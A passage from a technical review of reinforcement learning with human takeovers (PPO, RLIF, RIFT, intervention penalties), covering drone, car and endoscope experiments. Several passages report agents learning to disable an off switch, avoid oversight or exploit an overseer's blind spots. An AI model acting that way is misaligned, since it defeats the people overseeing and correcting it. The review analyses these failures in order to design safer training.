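Wang and colleagues then trained a real drone, 38 cm across, among foam-board pillars. It started with a policy trained in simulation and adjusted on 100,000 time steps of expert flying. A person with a remote control watched and intervened when necessary. The intervention rate fell substantially, but not to the under 1% seen in simulation. They attribute the difference to noisier sensors and a delay of up to 0.4 seconds between observation and action. They never tested the real drone without its overseer, which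 they considered unsafe, so the 0% result has no real-world counterpart.

### When imitation goes wrong

An imitation loss trains the policy to copy the human's action, even if that action is wrong. *ROVE* (2026) trains humanoid robots using interventions by remote operators, and treats those interventions as mixed in quality because the robots are hard to control. It also cites research in which a mismatch at the moment of takeover made a robot hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Similarly, a driver who takes over late may swerve harder than necessary, and the policy would learn to do the same.

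Squared error also works poorly when there are several good actions. If half the overseers avoid an obstacle by steering −0.5 and half by steering 0.5, the mean that minimises the loss is 0, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. Giving overseers consistent instructions reduces this problem. A policy that can represent several separate actions would handle it better than one that uses a single normal distribution.

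The weight α also needs tuning for each task, because its effect depends on the units of the action and the size of the advantages. Wang and colleagues used 2.0. A high weight can undo PPO's protection against large policy changes, because the imitation loss has no clip and all states share the same network. Their penalty on policy change covers only the steps the policy controlled, so the designer also has to measure how much the policy changes on human-driven steps.

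### Other ways to handle the human's actions

An alternative to masking is to treat the overseer as part of the environment. PPO then records the action it proposed on every step, as Krasowski and colleagues recommend, even when the overseer overrides it. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that this is possible when the executed action depends only on the state and on what the policy would do in that state, not on other features of the policy. An overseer who first runs the policy in a simulator and intervenes because of what it did there violates this condition. The overseer's habits also have to stay fairly stable, or the environment changes during training.

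Even where the conditions hold, PPO finds the best policy for driving with the overseer present. That policy may rely on the overseer to rescue it. If takeovers reduce its reward, it may also learn to prevent them in ways the designer did not intend. Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a grid game where a supervisor could stop the agent unless the agent first disabled an off switch. Two learned to disable the switch, including an evolution strategy, which searches for whatever policy earns the most reward with the supervisor present. The other two learned to disregard the interventions and left the switch alone. None of the four was PPO, but PPO trained on its own proposals has the same objective as the evolution strategy.

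Penalising blocked proposals can also have side effects. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) finds that updates making an invalid action less likely also make it less likely in unvisited states where it is valid, because the network shares features across states. A policy penalised for steering left beside a barrier might therefore steer left too rarely elsewhere.

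*Importance weights* correct mathematically for actions that another controller chose. The program multiplies each step's contribution by the policy's probability of the action divided by the human's. If the human's steering has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight for steering 0.5 is about 0.000004, so the correction almost ignores the human's action. If the human's standard deviation is 0.05, the weight is half as large. Nobody knows the true standard deviation, because a person produces one action per state and not a distribution. A model could estimate it from many takeovers, but small errors in a very low probability would produce large errors in the weights. A full correction also multiplies the weights of successive steps, so they soon become useless.

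Designers can also store the human's steps in a separate buffer and train the policy on them with an imitation loss. This loss uses neither advantages nor probability ratios, so the program can reuse the same corrections for many rounds, although PPO still discards its own steps after each one. Old corrections can make the policy worse if it has learned to drive better than the human.

Off-policy methods make fuller use of such data. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) stores the car's proposed action, the human's action and a marker for the intervention. It then trains a value estimate to be high for the human's action and low for the rejected proposal. *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) puts human actions in the replay buffer of TD3, another off-policy method, and prioritises them when selecting data for an update.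 In the UniIntervene++ paper, Deng and colleagues describe Sirius, a robot-learning system that reweights collected data according to when people took over.

| Approach | What the update uses | Condition | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking with imitation | Policy's steps for PPO, human's actions for imitation | Intervention depends only on the state | Copies poor corrections |
| Overseer as environment | Policy's proposals on every step | Overseer responds consistently to states and proposals | Policy depends on the overseer or avoids oversight |
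| Importance weights | Human's actions, reweighted | Known probabilities for the human's actions | Weights near zero or badly wrong |
| Off-policy learning | Both actions, from a replay buffer | A method other than PPO | Loses PPO's simplicity and stability |

### Values that include the overseer's skill

Masking removes the human's actions from the policy update, but the human's driving still affects the advantages of earlier steps. The value network is trained on returns that include the human's rescues. Langlois and Everitt prove that values learned from executed actions are the true values of the policy and overseer acting together, and Ma and colleagues prove the same for their method. These values are too high for the policy alone in any state where it would fail without the overseer and the overseer would save it.

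Suppose the policy usually brakes before a bend, in a state valued at −12. This time it keeps its speed and receives a reward of −1. The next state has a value of −100 without an overseer, because the policy alone would crash, and −10 with an overseer ready to take over.

| How the program values the next state | Value | One-step error for keeping speed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy drives alone and crashes | −100 | −88 |
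| The overseer rescues the car | −10 | +1.1 |
| The overseer rescues the car, with a penalty of 5 per step for 20 steps | −101 | −89 |
| The takeover ends the episode with no penalty | 0 | +11 |

The rescue changes the temporal-difference error from negative to positive, so PPO makes the dangerous action more likely even though the program masks every human-driven step. Generalised advantage estimation has the same problem over longer periods, because it adds errors from later steps, when the human was driving.

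An intervention penalty can restore the sign. In the example, 20 steps at 5 points each add up to a penalty of 91 points after discounting, close to the loss from the crash. A smaller penalty or a shorter takeover would leave the action looking too safe. The program masks the takeover steps in the policy update, but it must still calculate values and advantages through all of them, as Wang and colleagues do, so that the penalty reaches the decisions that led to the takeover. Even if the decisive action came 15 steps earlier, advantage estimation passes about 40% of an error back to it.

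The program could instead end the episode when the human takes over, but it must then give the takeover the value of a failure. If it assigns a value of zero, as it would for an ordinary ending, a takeover scores higher than driving on in any task where most rewards are negative.

The overseer also changes which situations the policy encounters. After a rescue, the policy resumes from a position it might never have reached alone, and it rarely encounters the consequences of its own mistakes. Xue and colleagues prove that the difference between the situations visited with and without the overseer is at most proportional to the intervention rate, with more weight on interventions where the overseer's policy and the learned policy differ strongly. The gap in return has a similar limit, so it closes as interventions disappear, but the guarantee is weak. With a discount factor of 0.99, a weighted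 intervention rate of 1% and policies that differ by half the maximum amount, the limit is 100 times the largest reward, which is already the most any policy could earn in total.

Ma and colleagues switch off all guidance at a fixed point in training, after which new data come from the policy alone. Doing the same with PPO would let its value network stop factoring human rescues into its estimates. This is practical in a simulator, but on a road it would expose people to the mistakes the overseer was there to prevent.

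### A procedure for one PPO update

The following procedure combines masking, imitation and an intervention penalty. It suits cases where an overseer takes over a moving car, with an adjustment for cases where an action proposed by the policy is blocked.

1. At each time step, record the state, the policy's proposal and its probability, the action carried out, who was in control, and the reward. Store the true reward separately from the intervention penalty.
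2. Subtract the penalty on steps where the overseer blocked a proposal or had control.
3. Calculate value targets and advantages over the whole drive, including the human-driven steps. If the program ends the episode at a takeover, use the value of a failure there, not zero.
4. Apply PPO's clipped objective to the steps the policy controlled. If the program rescales advantages, use only the steps in this objective to set the scale.
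5. If the overseer blocked an action because of the proposal itself, include that step in the clipped objective with the proposed action and the penalty. Never enter the replacement action as the policy's own.
6. Apply the imitation loss to human-driven steps, after removing corrections that the overseer judges to be mistakes. Mix in saved corrections from earlier rounds if there are few new ones.
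7. After each pass over the data, measure how far the policy has changed on both the policy's steps and the human's steps. Stop the update early if either change is too large.
8. Discard the steps used in the clipped objective, keep the human's corrections, and collect the next batch with the updated policy.

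## Turning interventions into reward

An intervention shows that the overseer judged the situation bad enough to act. An intervention penalty uses this judgement alongside a reward for good driving. Some researchers build the whole reward from interventions, so the designer no longer has to choose attributes and weights. People often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well, so interventions can be a useful signal even if the overseer drives badly.

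### Distance driven before a takeover

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road, using a single camera. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took control. Without discounting, the return is therefore the distance driven before the takeover. The policy started from random parameters and learned to follow the lane in a handful of episodes, using DDPG, an off-policy method, rather than PPO.

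This reward has no explicit penalty for a takeover. Driving forward always earns reward, so a takeover loses only the reward for the distance the car would otherwise have covered. A stationary car earns nothing, so the policy cannot gain reward by keeping the car still.

The discount factor was 0.9, so at ten decisions a second, a takeover five seconds away lowers the value of driving at a steady speed by only 0.5%. Such a short horizon may be enough for lane keeping, where a steering error soon leads to trouble, but not for a manoeuvre that the car has to plan in advance.

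After each takeover, the driver returned the car to the centre of the lane while the program updated the policy. None of the driver's actions entered the training data, so PPO could use the same setup without masking, although it would probably need many more episodes.

The safety driver sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to the policy, such as another driver wanting to use the road. The safety driver could then choose "undo", which discarded the episode and restored the policy to its earlier state. With PPO, the program could leave the episode out of the batch. The safety driver has to discard only episodes where the policy didn't cause the takeover, because discarding those that merely went badly would hide the policy's mistakes.

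Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that a car trained this way may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in the UK. Their lane-following task did not test this.

### Three ways to penalise a takeover

Other designs keep a reward for the task and subtract a penalty for interventions. They differ in which steps they penalise.

An *onset penalty* applies once, on the first step under human control. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses one to train cars with TD3 in two CARLA tasks, a left turn and a congested motorway. The penalty is 10 points, the same as for a collision. It does not apply to later steps of the intervention because those result from the human's actions.

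A *per-step penalty* applies for as long as the overseer has control, as in Wang and colleagues' Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning.

A *lead-up penalty* applies to the last few steps before the takeover, while the policy is still in control. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, used one to train a robot arm. If *t* is the last step before the takeover, the new reward is

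$$\tilde r_{t-i} = r_{t-i} - c\,\rho^{\,i}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, I-1$$

Here *c* is the size of the penalty, *I* is the number of steps it covers, and ρ reduces it for earlier steps, which are less likely to have caused the takeover. Iavorskaia and colleagues set *I* to 3 and ρ to 0.6. They penalised only the first two interventions in an episode, so that the penalties in a bad episode could not add up to more than the reward for success.

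Suppose an episode has five steps. The overseer controls steps 3 and 4, and the policy controls the rest. The table uses a penalty of 10 for all three designs and a ρ of 0.6 for the lead-up penalty.

| Step | In control | Onset penalty | Per-step penalty | Lead-up penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | Policy | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | Overseer | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | Overseer | 0 | −10 | 0 |
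| 5 | Policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | −10 | −20 | −16 |

If the overseer kept control for 20 steps instead of two, the per-step total would rise to −200 and the other two would stay the same. A per-step penalty tracks the overseer's workload, and a long rescue may well follow a serious mistake, but it also penalises the policy when the overseer is slow to hand back control. An onset penalty instead doubles when the overseer hands back control too soon and has to take over again. The cap in Res-HIL limits such repeated penalties, but it also leaves every takeover after the second unpenalised.

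When PPO masks the overseer's steps, an onset or per-step penalty affects the policy only through the advantages of earlier steps. A lead-up penalty applies directly to the policy's own actions. PPO collects a whole batch before updating, so this penalty is easy to add afterwards. However, at ten steps a second, three steps cover only 0.3 seconds of driving. If the overseer takes 1.5 seconds to react, the mistake lies outside this window, and the penalty may fall on the policy's attempt to recover.

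Iavorskaia and colleagues tested their penalty by removing it on the easiest of their five tasks, putting a peg in a hole. The full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, the robot reached 92% and had not converged after 30 minutes. This effect is large given that, with a *c* of 0.05, the penalty can take at most 0.2 points from an episode, compared with 10 points for success. The task reward arrives only at the end of an episode, so the penalty probably helps by giving the learner earlier feedback about which actions lead to trouble. Removing the imitation loss had a larger effect, reducing success to 20%.

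### Does an onset penalty leave the best policy unchanged?

Wu and colleagues claim that their onset penalty does not change which policy is best, because it is a form of potential-based shaping. They assume that the human always intervenes when the next state would be unacceptable, and always judges the same state in the same way. They give every unacceptable state a potential of −*c*/γ and every other state a potential of 0. The shaping term for entering an unacceptable state is then

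$$\gamma\left(-\frac{c}{\gamma}\right) - 0 = -c$$

This equals the onset penalty. The proof also covers steps between two acceptable states, where the term is 0, but it omits the step on which the car leaves an unacceptable state. The shaping term for that step is

$$\gamma \cdot 0 - \left(-\frac{c}{\gamma}\right) = +\frac{c}{\gamma}$$

With the penalty of 10 and discount factor of 0.95, potential-based shaping would subtract 10 points when the car enters the state and add about 10.5 when it leaves. If the car leaves one step later, discounting reduces the gain to 10, so the two cancel. Under the onset penalty, the car never regains the 10 points, so the penalty is not potential-based.

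In the five-step episode, the same is true of a potential that depends on who has control. Suppose the potential is −10 while the overseer has control and 0 otherwise, with no discounting.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Potential-based term | Onset penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| 4 | −10 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
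| Total | | | 0 | −10 |

The potential-based term adds the 10 points back when the policy regains control. If the episode ended during the takeover, the final potential would have to be 0, so the term would add the points back then.

An onset penalty can therefore change which policy is best. Suppose a car can take a fast route that earns 8 points but always leads to one takeover, or a slow route that earns 6 points without one. Under the original reward, the fast route is better. An onset penalty of 10 reduces its total to −2, which makes the slow route better. With the potential-based term, the fast route still earns 8 points and remains the better choice.

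Designers usually want the penalty to change the best policy. A rescue prevents a crash that would have lowered the car's return, so the penalty has to lower it instead, which it cannot do if the car gets the points back. Setting the penalty equal to the collision penalty, as Wu and colleagues did, therefore makes sense even though the theorem fails. Leaving the best policy unchanged would help only if the reward already made the car avoid every situation that needs a rescue.

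Wu and colleagues concede that their assumption is hard to satisfy in practice. An overseer's judgement varies with their physical and mental state, different people judge differently, and nobody can classify camera-like images with perfect accuracy. But the offset would still be missing even with a perfectly consistent overseer.

### Learning from interventions alone

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses no task reward. The learner receives −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step, including those under the overseer's control. In the paper's example, a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that imitates the driver learns to brake hard, whereas a policy that avoids interventions can learn to stay out of that situation.

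RLIF uses an off-policy method that learns from both the policy's and the overseer's actions. Luo and colleagues tested it on simulated robots with trained policies as overseers. Each overseer used one policy to act and a separate estimate of returns to judge the learner. The overseer intervened with a probability of about 95% if its own action looked better than the learner's by more than a set margin, and about 5% otherwise.

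The table compares RLIF with the best of four versions of DAgger, which imitates the overseer's actions. A score of 100 is expert performance. The overseers' own scores are approximate.

| Task | Overseer's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random interventions | Best DAgger version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 |
| Turning a pen with a robot hand | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
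| Walking on two legs | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 |
| Walking on two legs | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 |
| Hopping | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 |
| Hopping | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

With weak overseers, RLIF did far better than the overseer or the imitation methods. With the strongest overseer on the walking task, one version of DAgger did slightly better than RLIF. The high scores with random interventions are odd, because such interventions don't indicate which actions were bad. Some of RLIF's skill presumably came from its small initial dataset and the overseer's own actions.

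These overseers were weak only at acting. They judged the learner using a separate estimate of returns, which supplied much of the information a task reward normally would. RLIF's performance fell when Luo and colleagues made this estimate less accurate.

They also prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Under their assumptions, the gap is at most the smaller of two shortfalls, that of the overseer's own policy and that of the policy behind the overseer's judgement, plus

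$$\frac{\delta\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here δ is the margin by which an action must look worse before the overseer intervenes, and ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the overseer's two policies. With a margin of 1 point, disagreement in 10% of states and a discount factor of 0.99, this term is 10 points. The guarantee therefore weakens as the overseer becomes more tolerant.

In two further experiments, a person supervised a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, reaching 100% success in about 20 minutes, including resets. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. A car can avoid intervention by parking, but neither of these tasks has an obvious way to avoid intervention without doing the task.

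### What avoiding interventions leaves open

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, examine this gap in a setting where the overseer can only press an emergency stop. A stop shows that an action was bad but not what the policy should have done.

A policy can be represented by how often it visits each combination of state and action. The possible visit frequencies form a many-sided shape, and the policies with the fewest interventions lie on one of its faces. If the overseer stops every action that differs from the best one, that face shrinks to a single point, so avoiding interventions is enough to find the best policy. If the overseer stops only one action in one state, the face contains many policies, most of which may be useless.

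RLIF has no further information for choosing among these policies. Its learning method also rewards randomness, so in theory it selects the most random behaviour that the overseer never stops. Pronovost and colleagues propose a method called RIFT, which starts from a policy trained on demonstrations and penalises departures from it. The reward at each step becomes

$$-\phi(s,a) - \omega\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

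The first term is the probability that the overseer intervenes. The second measures how far the current policy's action probabilities differ from those of the starting policy, π<sub>0</sub>, and ω sets its weight. When ω is small, training prioritises avoiding interventions, and among behaviours that avoid them equally well, it favours those closer to the starting policy. PPO could use a similar term, although Pronovost and colleagues used a version of SAC. Clipping would not replace this term, because it compares the policy with the previous round's policy, not a fixed starting point.

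They tested both methods on simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft, with programs acting as overseers. The main overseer intervened when an action looked worse than the best action by more than a threshold. They then made this overseer react late, miss interventions or stop good behaviour at random. The table shows the share of successful landings when the policy flew without the overseer.

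| Overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay or added errors | 62–66% | 99% |
| Reacts 8 steps late | 27% | 100% |
| Reacts 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for intervention | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of those steps | 20% | 95% |
| Wrongly stops about 80% of good episodes | 47% | 92% |
| Wrongly stops about 99% of good episodes | 59% | 61% |

RIFT's advantage depends on a starting policy that contains information about the task that the interventions do not supply. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy trained only to avoid interventions, that policy landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT barely improved it.

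Their experiments also had no human overseers and used 2.5 million training steps. At ten steps a second, a person would have to watch for 69 hours.

In another test, they removed the intervention penalty but treated each stop as an ordinary end to the episode, with no future reward. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. Ending an episode can therefore act as a large hidden penalty, as it does in Kendall and colleagues' reward. Pronovost and colleagues instead add the estimated value of the next state, so that only the chosen penalty discourages interventions. With PPO, this works only if the value network does not overestimate what the policy could achieve alone from that state.

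### How the policy can avoid takeovers and still drive badly

A policy can learn to avoid interventions by making no progress. When Pronovost and colleagues' overseer intervened only to stop fast descents near the ground, RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. Under RLIF's reward, a parked car earns 0, the highest possible return, unless the overseer also intervenes when the car is stuck.

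A reward for progress helps only if the penalty for interventions is not too large. As with collision penalties, a car that still needs frequent takeovers may earn more reward by staying parked, so the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the policy improves. An overseer can also intervene when the car waits without a reason, which penalises the waiting too.

A policy can also learn dangerous behaviour that the overseer does not notice. In one version of the landing task, the overseer checked only the spacecraft's horizontal movement, and some RIFT policies crashed into the ground. A blind spot like this is worse than random lapses. When the overseer missed 99% of interventions at random, every kind of bad behaviour still carried some risk of a penalty, and RIFT succeeded in 95% of landings.

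A car might have two equally dangerous ways to pass a parked van. If the overseer stops one 90% of the time and the other 10%, and each takeover carries a penalty of 10, the expected penalty is 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The policy will learn to choose the one the overseer stops less often. To prevent this, the designer should keep a collision penalty in the reward and make it at least as large as the takeover penalty. Otherwise, the car would lose less reward by crashing unnoticed than by being rescued.

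If the penalty for a takeover is too small, the policy may rely on the overseer to prevent crashes. Suppose braking before a bend loses 3 points of reward through lost time, and keeping speed leads to a takeover 20% of the time. With a penalty of 10 points, keeping speed loses only 2 points on average, so the policy does not brake. Without the overseer, it could crash on one bend in five. Braking is the better choice only if the penalty exceeds 3/0.2, or 15 points.

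*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) varied the intervention penalty for a simulated running robot. Larger penalties made the robot safer when it later ran without intervention, but lowered its return. With a planner deciding when to intervene, any penalty above zero was enough to teach the robot to be safe, but with simple hand-written rules the penalty had to be fairly large. The right penalty therefore depends on the overseer as well as the task.

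An overseer who intervenes too readily can make the policy overcautious. In another landing experiment by Pronovost and colleagues, the overseer also stopped descents at speeds that an expert would use. RIFT learned to land more slowly than either the expert or its starting policy, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. This did no harm in the landing task, but a car that joins a motorway too slowly is dangerous.

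A larger penalty for takeovers discourages the policy from relying on rescue, but it also punishes safe driving more when the overseer intervenes unnecessarily. If a safe overtaking manoeuvre gains 2 points and a nervous overseer interrupts it 30% of the time, a penalty of 10 means an average loss of 3 points, and the policy stops overtaking. A penalty of 15 raises the average loss to 4.5 points. The overseer can review the recorded takeovers before each PPO update and remove the penalty from any that were unnecessary. The penalty can then be large enough to discourage reliance on rescue without punishing safe driving.

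## What the experiments with human intervention show

Most of the takeover experiments described so far used a trained policy as the overseer instead of a person, or a learner other than PPO. Wang and colleagues' drone experiment was an exception. Two later teams have also built complete systems in which a person takes over from a PPO policy during training, one for driving a simulated car and the other for steering an endoscope through a simulated colon. Both teams report better controllers than PPO produces alone, but neither counts the collisions during training.

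### Lane changes with a human driver

In *Research on reinforcement learning based on PPO algorithm for human-machine intervention*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on three tasks in CARLA: changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right, and following another car. The policy receives a small camera image. In the lane-change tasks, the car travels at 5 m/s and the vehicles ahead of it at 3 m/s.

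The driver takes over by turning a steering wheel and lets go once the car is driving acceptably. The action that the car carries out is

$$a_t = \chi_t\,a_t^{H} + (1-\chi_t)\,a_t^{\pi}$$

Here *a*<sup>H</sup> is the driver's action, *a*<sup>π</sup> is the policy's, and χ is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise, so the two actions are never blended.

The program keeps the policy's steps in one buffer and the driver's in another, and each update uses a sample from both. The policy's share of the sample is

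$$\alpha = \max\left(\frac{R_{\text{agent}}}{R_{\text{human}} + R_{\text{agent}}},\ 0.2\right)$$

where *R*<sub>agent</sub> is the policy's average reward over its last ten episodes and *R*<sub>human</sub> is the driver's average. If the driver averages 0.6 and the policy 0.2, a quarter of the sample comes from the policy. Once the share passes a threshold, the program stops using the driver's buffer, and the driver steps in only when the car is about to get into trouble.

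This formula works only if the rewards are positive, and early in training the policy's rewards were mostly negative. With average rewards of −0.8 for the policy and 0.6 for the driver, the formula gives a share of 4, or 400% of the sample. Shi and colleagues do not explain how their program handles such cases.

The lane-change reward is a weighted sum of four terms, plus a collision penalty, a bonus for completing the lane change, and a penalty at the start of each takeover.

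| Term | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gap to the vehicle in front, *d* | −(1/*d*)² | −0.01 at 10 m; −1 at 1 m |
| Change in steering angle, Δδ | −e<sup>\|Δδ\|</sup> | −1 if the steering stays the same |
| Distance from the lane centre, *x*, after the lane change | −1/(1 + e<sup>−\|x\|</sup>) | −0.5 at the centre; −0.73 at 1 m |
| Change in distance to the target, Δ*D* | \|Δ*D*\| | 0.5 after moving 0.5 m closer or further away |

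The last formula, as printed, gives the same reward for driving away from the target as for driving towards it. The steering and centring terms are negative even when the car drives perfectly, so the collision penalty has to outweigh the negative reward the car would avoid by ending the episode early.

Shi and colleagues compared four training schedules. The policy trained alone in one, and in the other three a driver supervised 10, 30 or 50 consecutive episodes after every 100 episodes. The table shows the number of episodes until training converged and the share of test drives that the policy then passed.

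| Supervised episodes after every 100 | Left lane change | Right lane change | Car following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,892 episodes; 83% | 1,586 episodes; 82% | 1,926 episodes; 81% |
| 10 | 978 episodes; 86% | 893 episodes; 85% | 1,455 episodes; 82% |
| 30 | 791 episodes; 96% | 852 episodes; 96% | 886 episodes; 91% |
| 50 | 889 episodes; 95% | 796 episodes; 96% | 874 episodes; 93% |

Ten supervised episodes nearly halved the training needed for lane changes but hardly improved the pass rate. Thirty episodes improved both, and fifty brought little further improvement. Shi and colleagues suggest that too much intervention limits how much the policy explores. They recommend that the driver control 20–30% of steps in lane changes and 30–50% in car following, where controlling speed in dense traffic is harder to learn.

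If the episode counts include the supervised episodes, the driver watched about 180 of the 791 episodes in the left lane change. At an average of 30 seconds each, that is about an hour and a half in a run of six and a half hours. The driver made learning faster, but the policy did most of its trial and error unsupervised, in the other 600 or so episodes. On a road, someone would have to supervise those episodes as well.

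The driver's skill made little difference. Six people aged 22 to 25 each supervised a lane-change run, overseeing 30 episodes after every 100. The two without a driving licence produced policies that passed 92% and 93% of tests. Two licensed drivers reached 93% and 95%, and two who also had ten minutes of practice reached 95% and 96%. Training took between 7.7 and 8.6 hours. Even the unlicensed drivers did better than PPO alone, which passed 82–83%. This supports the idea that a person can help without driving especially well.

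Six people are too few to establish that skill hardly matters, and the tests may also be too small to detect an effect. If each pass rate comes from 100 drives, like the trajectories Shi and colleagues plot, chance alone would often produce a four-point gap. The rise from 83% to 96% is harder to attribute to chance in testing. But the table gives only one result per schedule, so it doesn't show how much results would vary if training were repeated.

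The update has a more basic problem. Shi and colleagues replay stored human actions in PPO's clipped objective, and they describe neither masking nor any correction to the probability ratio. They do add an imitation term. In the publisher's web version, the loss that the program minimises is

$$L_{\text{new}} = -L^{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_1 M - \lambda_2 H - \lambda_3\,\lVert a_t - \pi_\theta(s_t)\rVert^2$$

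*M* is the value network's error, *H* measures the policy's randomness, and the last term compares the recorded action with the policy's. If the driver steers 0.5 and the policy steers 0, the squared distance is 0.25. If the policy moves to −0.5, the squared distance rises to 1, and the loss falls because the term is subtracted. This pushes the policy away from the driver's action, so the term needs a plus sign. The main text of Wang and colleagues' paper has the same kind of mistake. Supervised training worked better, so Shi and colleagues' program probably had the correct sign, unless the term had little influence.

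Some of the reported improvements also don't match the results. A summary table lists the gain in the left-lane pass rate as 14.46%, but a rise from 83% to 96% is a gain of 15.66%. The 14.46% figure is the gain from 83% to 95%, the pass rate for the schedule with 50 supervised episodes. Three other percentages are off by 0.3 to 2.5 points. These errors don't change which schedules did best.

Finally, Shi and colleagues tested the car on a 200-metre route with traffic lights and 5, 10 or 15 other vehicles. They report that it drove safely in all three conditions, at close to its target speed of 5 m/s. A handwritten formula controlled the braking at red lights, so PPO alone did not produce this result.

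### Steering an endoscope

Ordinary endoscopy perforates the bowel in 0.1% to 0.3% of insertions, according to *Safe Navigation for Robotic Digestive Endoscopy via Human Intervention-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The paper's system, HI-PPO, steers the tip of a simulated endoscope. The policy receives a camera image and the position of a target point in the middle of the deepest visible part of the passage. A separate network estimates depth to find this point. Every tenth of a second, the policy moves the tip by up to 1 mm along each axis or bends it by 5 degrees.

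While the target is visible, the reward is

$$r_t = 1 - \frac{\text{distance from the target to the image centre, in pixels}}{64}$$

The endoscope earns 0.75 points when the target is 16 pixels from the centre and loses 0.5 points for each step in which the target is out of sight. It earns 10 points for reaching the end of the colon and loses 10 for returning to the start. If it stays still with the target in the centre, it earns 10 points in one second, as much as for reaching the end. The reward has no term for touching the wall, so contact lowers the reward only if it affects the view or a person decides to intervene.

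HI-PPO adds three mechanisms to PPO. In one, *enhanced exploration*, a person takes over with the keyboard when the endoscope is stuck or in danger, holding a key longer to give a stronger command. The person's actions then become part of the training data.

The *reward-penalty adjustment* subtracts 2.5 points when a takeover begins. The formula applies this penalty once, but the printed algorithm applies it at every step of the takeover, so a three-second takeover would lose 75 points instead of 2.5.

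The *behaviour-cloning term* rewards the policy for choosing actions similar to the person's. A later formula instead uses the divergence between the policy's action probabilities and the person's, weighted more heavily where the person's actions turned out better than the policy's. Because PPO maximises the objective and the divergence is added to it, a positive weight would reward the policy for differing from the person. The formula also requires the probabilities of the person's actions, which key presses do not provide.

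Like Shi and colleagues, Tan and colleagues store experience in a buffer and replay it. Their program is more likely to replay steps where the value network was badly wrong or where the person did much better than the policy. The printed algorithm never empties the buffer, so PPO would learn from actions that much older policies chose.

When the target disappears, a safety rule stops the endoscope's forward motion, and after five seconds it slowly withdraws the tip along its recent path. The algorithm stores the altered action as if the policy had chosen it, which is one of the recording errors that bias PPO's update.

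Tan and colleagues trained PPO and HI-PPO five times each, for two million steps, on a simple simulated colon. People intervened only early in training. The researchers kept the 200 policies with the highest success rates, continued training them on a more complex colon, and kept the best ten for testing on a third colon. They compared HI-PPO with SAC, ordinary PPO, a constrained version of PPO, and a human expert.

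The table gives a safety score and the average distance from the colon's centre line, which Tan and colleagues treat as the ideal path. The safety score starts at 1 and falls when the tip comes too close to the wall, collides with it or presses hard on it.

| Controller | Distance, average of six segments | Distance in the sigmoid colon | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13.73 mm | 20.12 mm | 0.695 |
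| PPO | 14.14 mm | 33.38 mm | 0.732 |
| Constrained PPO | 10.70 mm | 22.15 mm | 0.783 |
| HI-PPO | 8.02 mm | 16.15 mm | 0.862 |
| Human expert | 8.03 mm | 17.12 mm | 0.885 |

HI-PPO followed the centre line as closely as the expert did, but its safety score was slightly lower. Tan and colleagues cite 10 mm as a safe margin for robot-assisted colon surgery. Both HI-PPO and the expert exceeded that margin in the sigmoid colon, a long and sharply curved segment.

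A method can get a better safety score despite causing more collisions. In the sigmoid colon, HI-PPO hit the wall 8 times and PPO 29 times. In the rectum, HI-PPO hit it 10 times and PPO 6 times, but HI-PPO still scored better, 0.77 against 0.59. Its collisions there were gentler, mostly between 2.0 and 2.8 newtons, compared with 3.5 to 5.0 for PPO. Tan and colleagues describe HI-PPO's 10 collisions as the lower count, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

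They also trained versions with some of the mechanisms removed. Averaging their results over the six segments gives the following distances.

| Mechanisms | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 14.1 mm |
| Penalty only | 12.5 mm |
| Takeovers only | 11.9 mm |
| Imitation only | 11.7 mm |
| Penalty and imitation | 10.9 mm |
| Takeovers and penalty | 10.5 mm |
| Takeovers and imitation | 9.9 mm |
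| All three | 8.0 mm |

Takeovers, the penalty for them and imitation of the person each helped, with the penalty helping least. Takeovers with a penalty but no imitation still beat ordinary PPO, whereas the same combination nearly doubled collisions for Wang and colleagues' drone. It is unclear how the versions without takeovers could penalise takeovers or imitate the person.

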